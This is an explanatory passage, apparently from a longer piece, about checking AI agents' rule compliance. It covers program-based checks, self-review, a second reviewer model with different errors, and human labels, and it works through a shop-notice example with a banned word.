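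The GUARD researchers combined program checks with self-review. Before each task, a model turns the instructions into a fixed checklist. After the task, a program tests what it can by running the agent's actions on a copy of the environment, and the model judges the remaining items one by one. The system accepts an edit to the agent's rules only if its gains outweigh the failures it introduces. None of the 19 edits accepted using these program checks made the agent worse overall, and the agent's average score never dropped when the tasks changed. The researchers also prove that self-review scores can't fall on the tasks used to accept an edit, but those scores can still be wrong if the model misreads a checklist item.

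A separate model can help with rules that no program can check. For example, after Ferraz and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, Mistral's self-critique loop raised joint compliance on real requests instead of lowering it.

The second model doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as its mistakes differ from the first model's. Suppose it reviews the 845 approved notices and approves 95% of the compliant ones, 20% of those with "guarantee" and 40% of those with "guaranteed". About 698 notices remain, and 90.5% of them comply. The share with "guaranteed" falls to 8.6%, and it would keep falling with further rounds. If the second model misread the ban exactly as the first did, that share would rise instead.

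Human labels can settle what a rule means. Even Constitutional AI, which trained for harmlessness without human labels, used them for helpfulness, and crowdworkers judged the final models. About 21% of the shop's 845 approved notices break the rule, so someone who knows that the ban covers "guaranteed" and reads 20 of the notices at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one violation.
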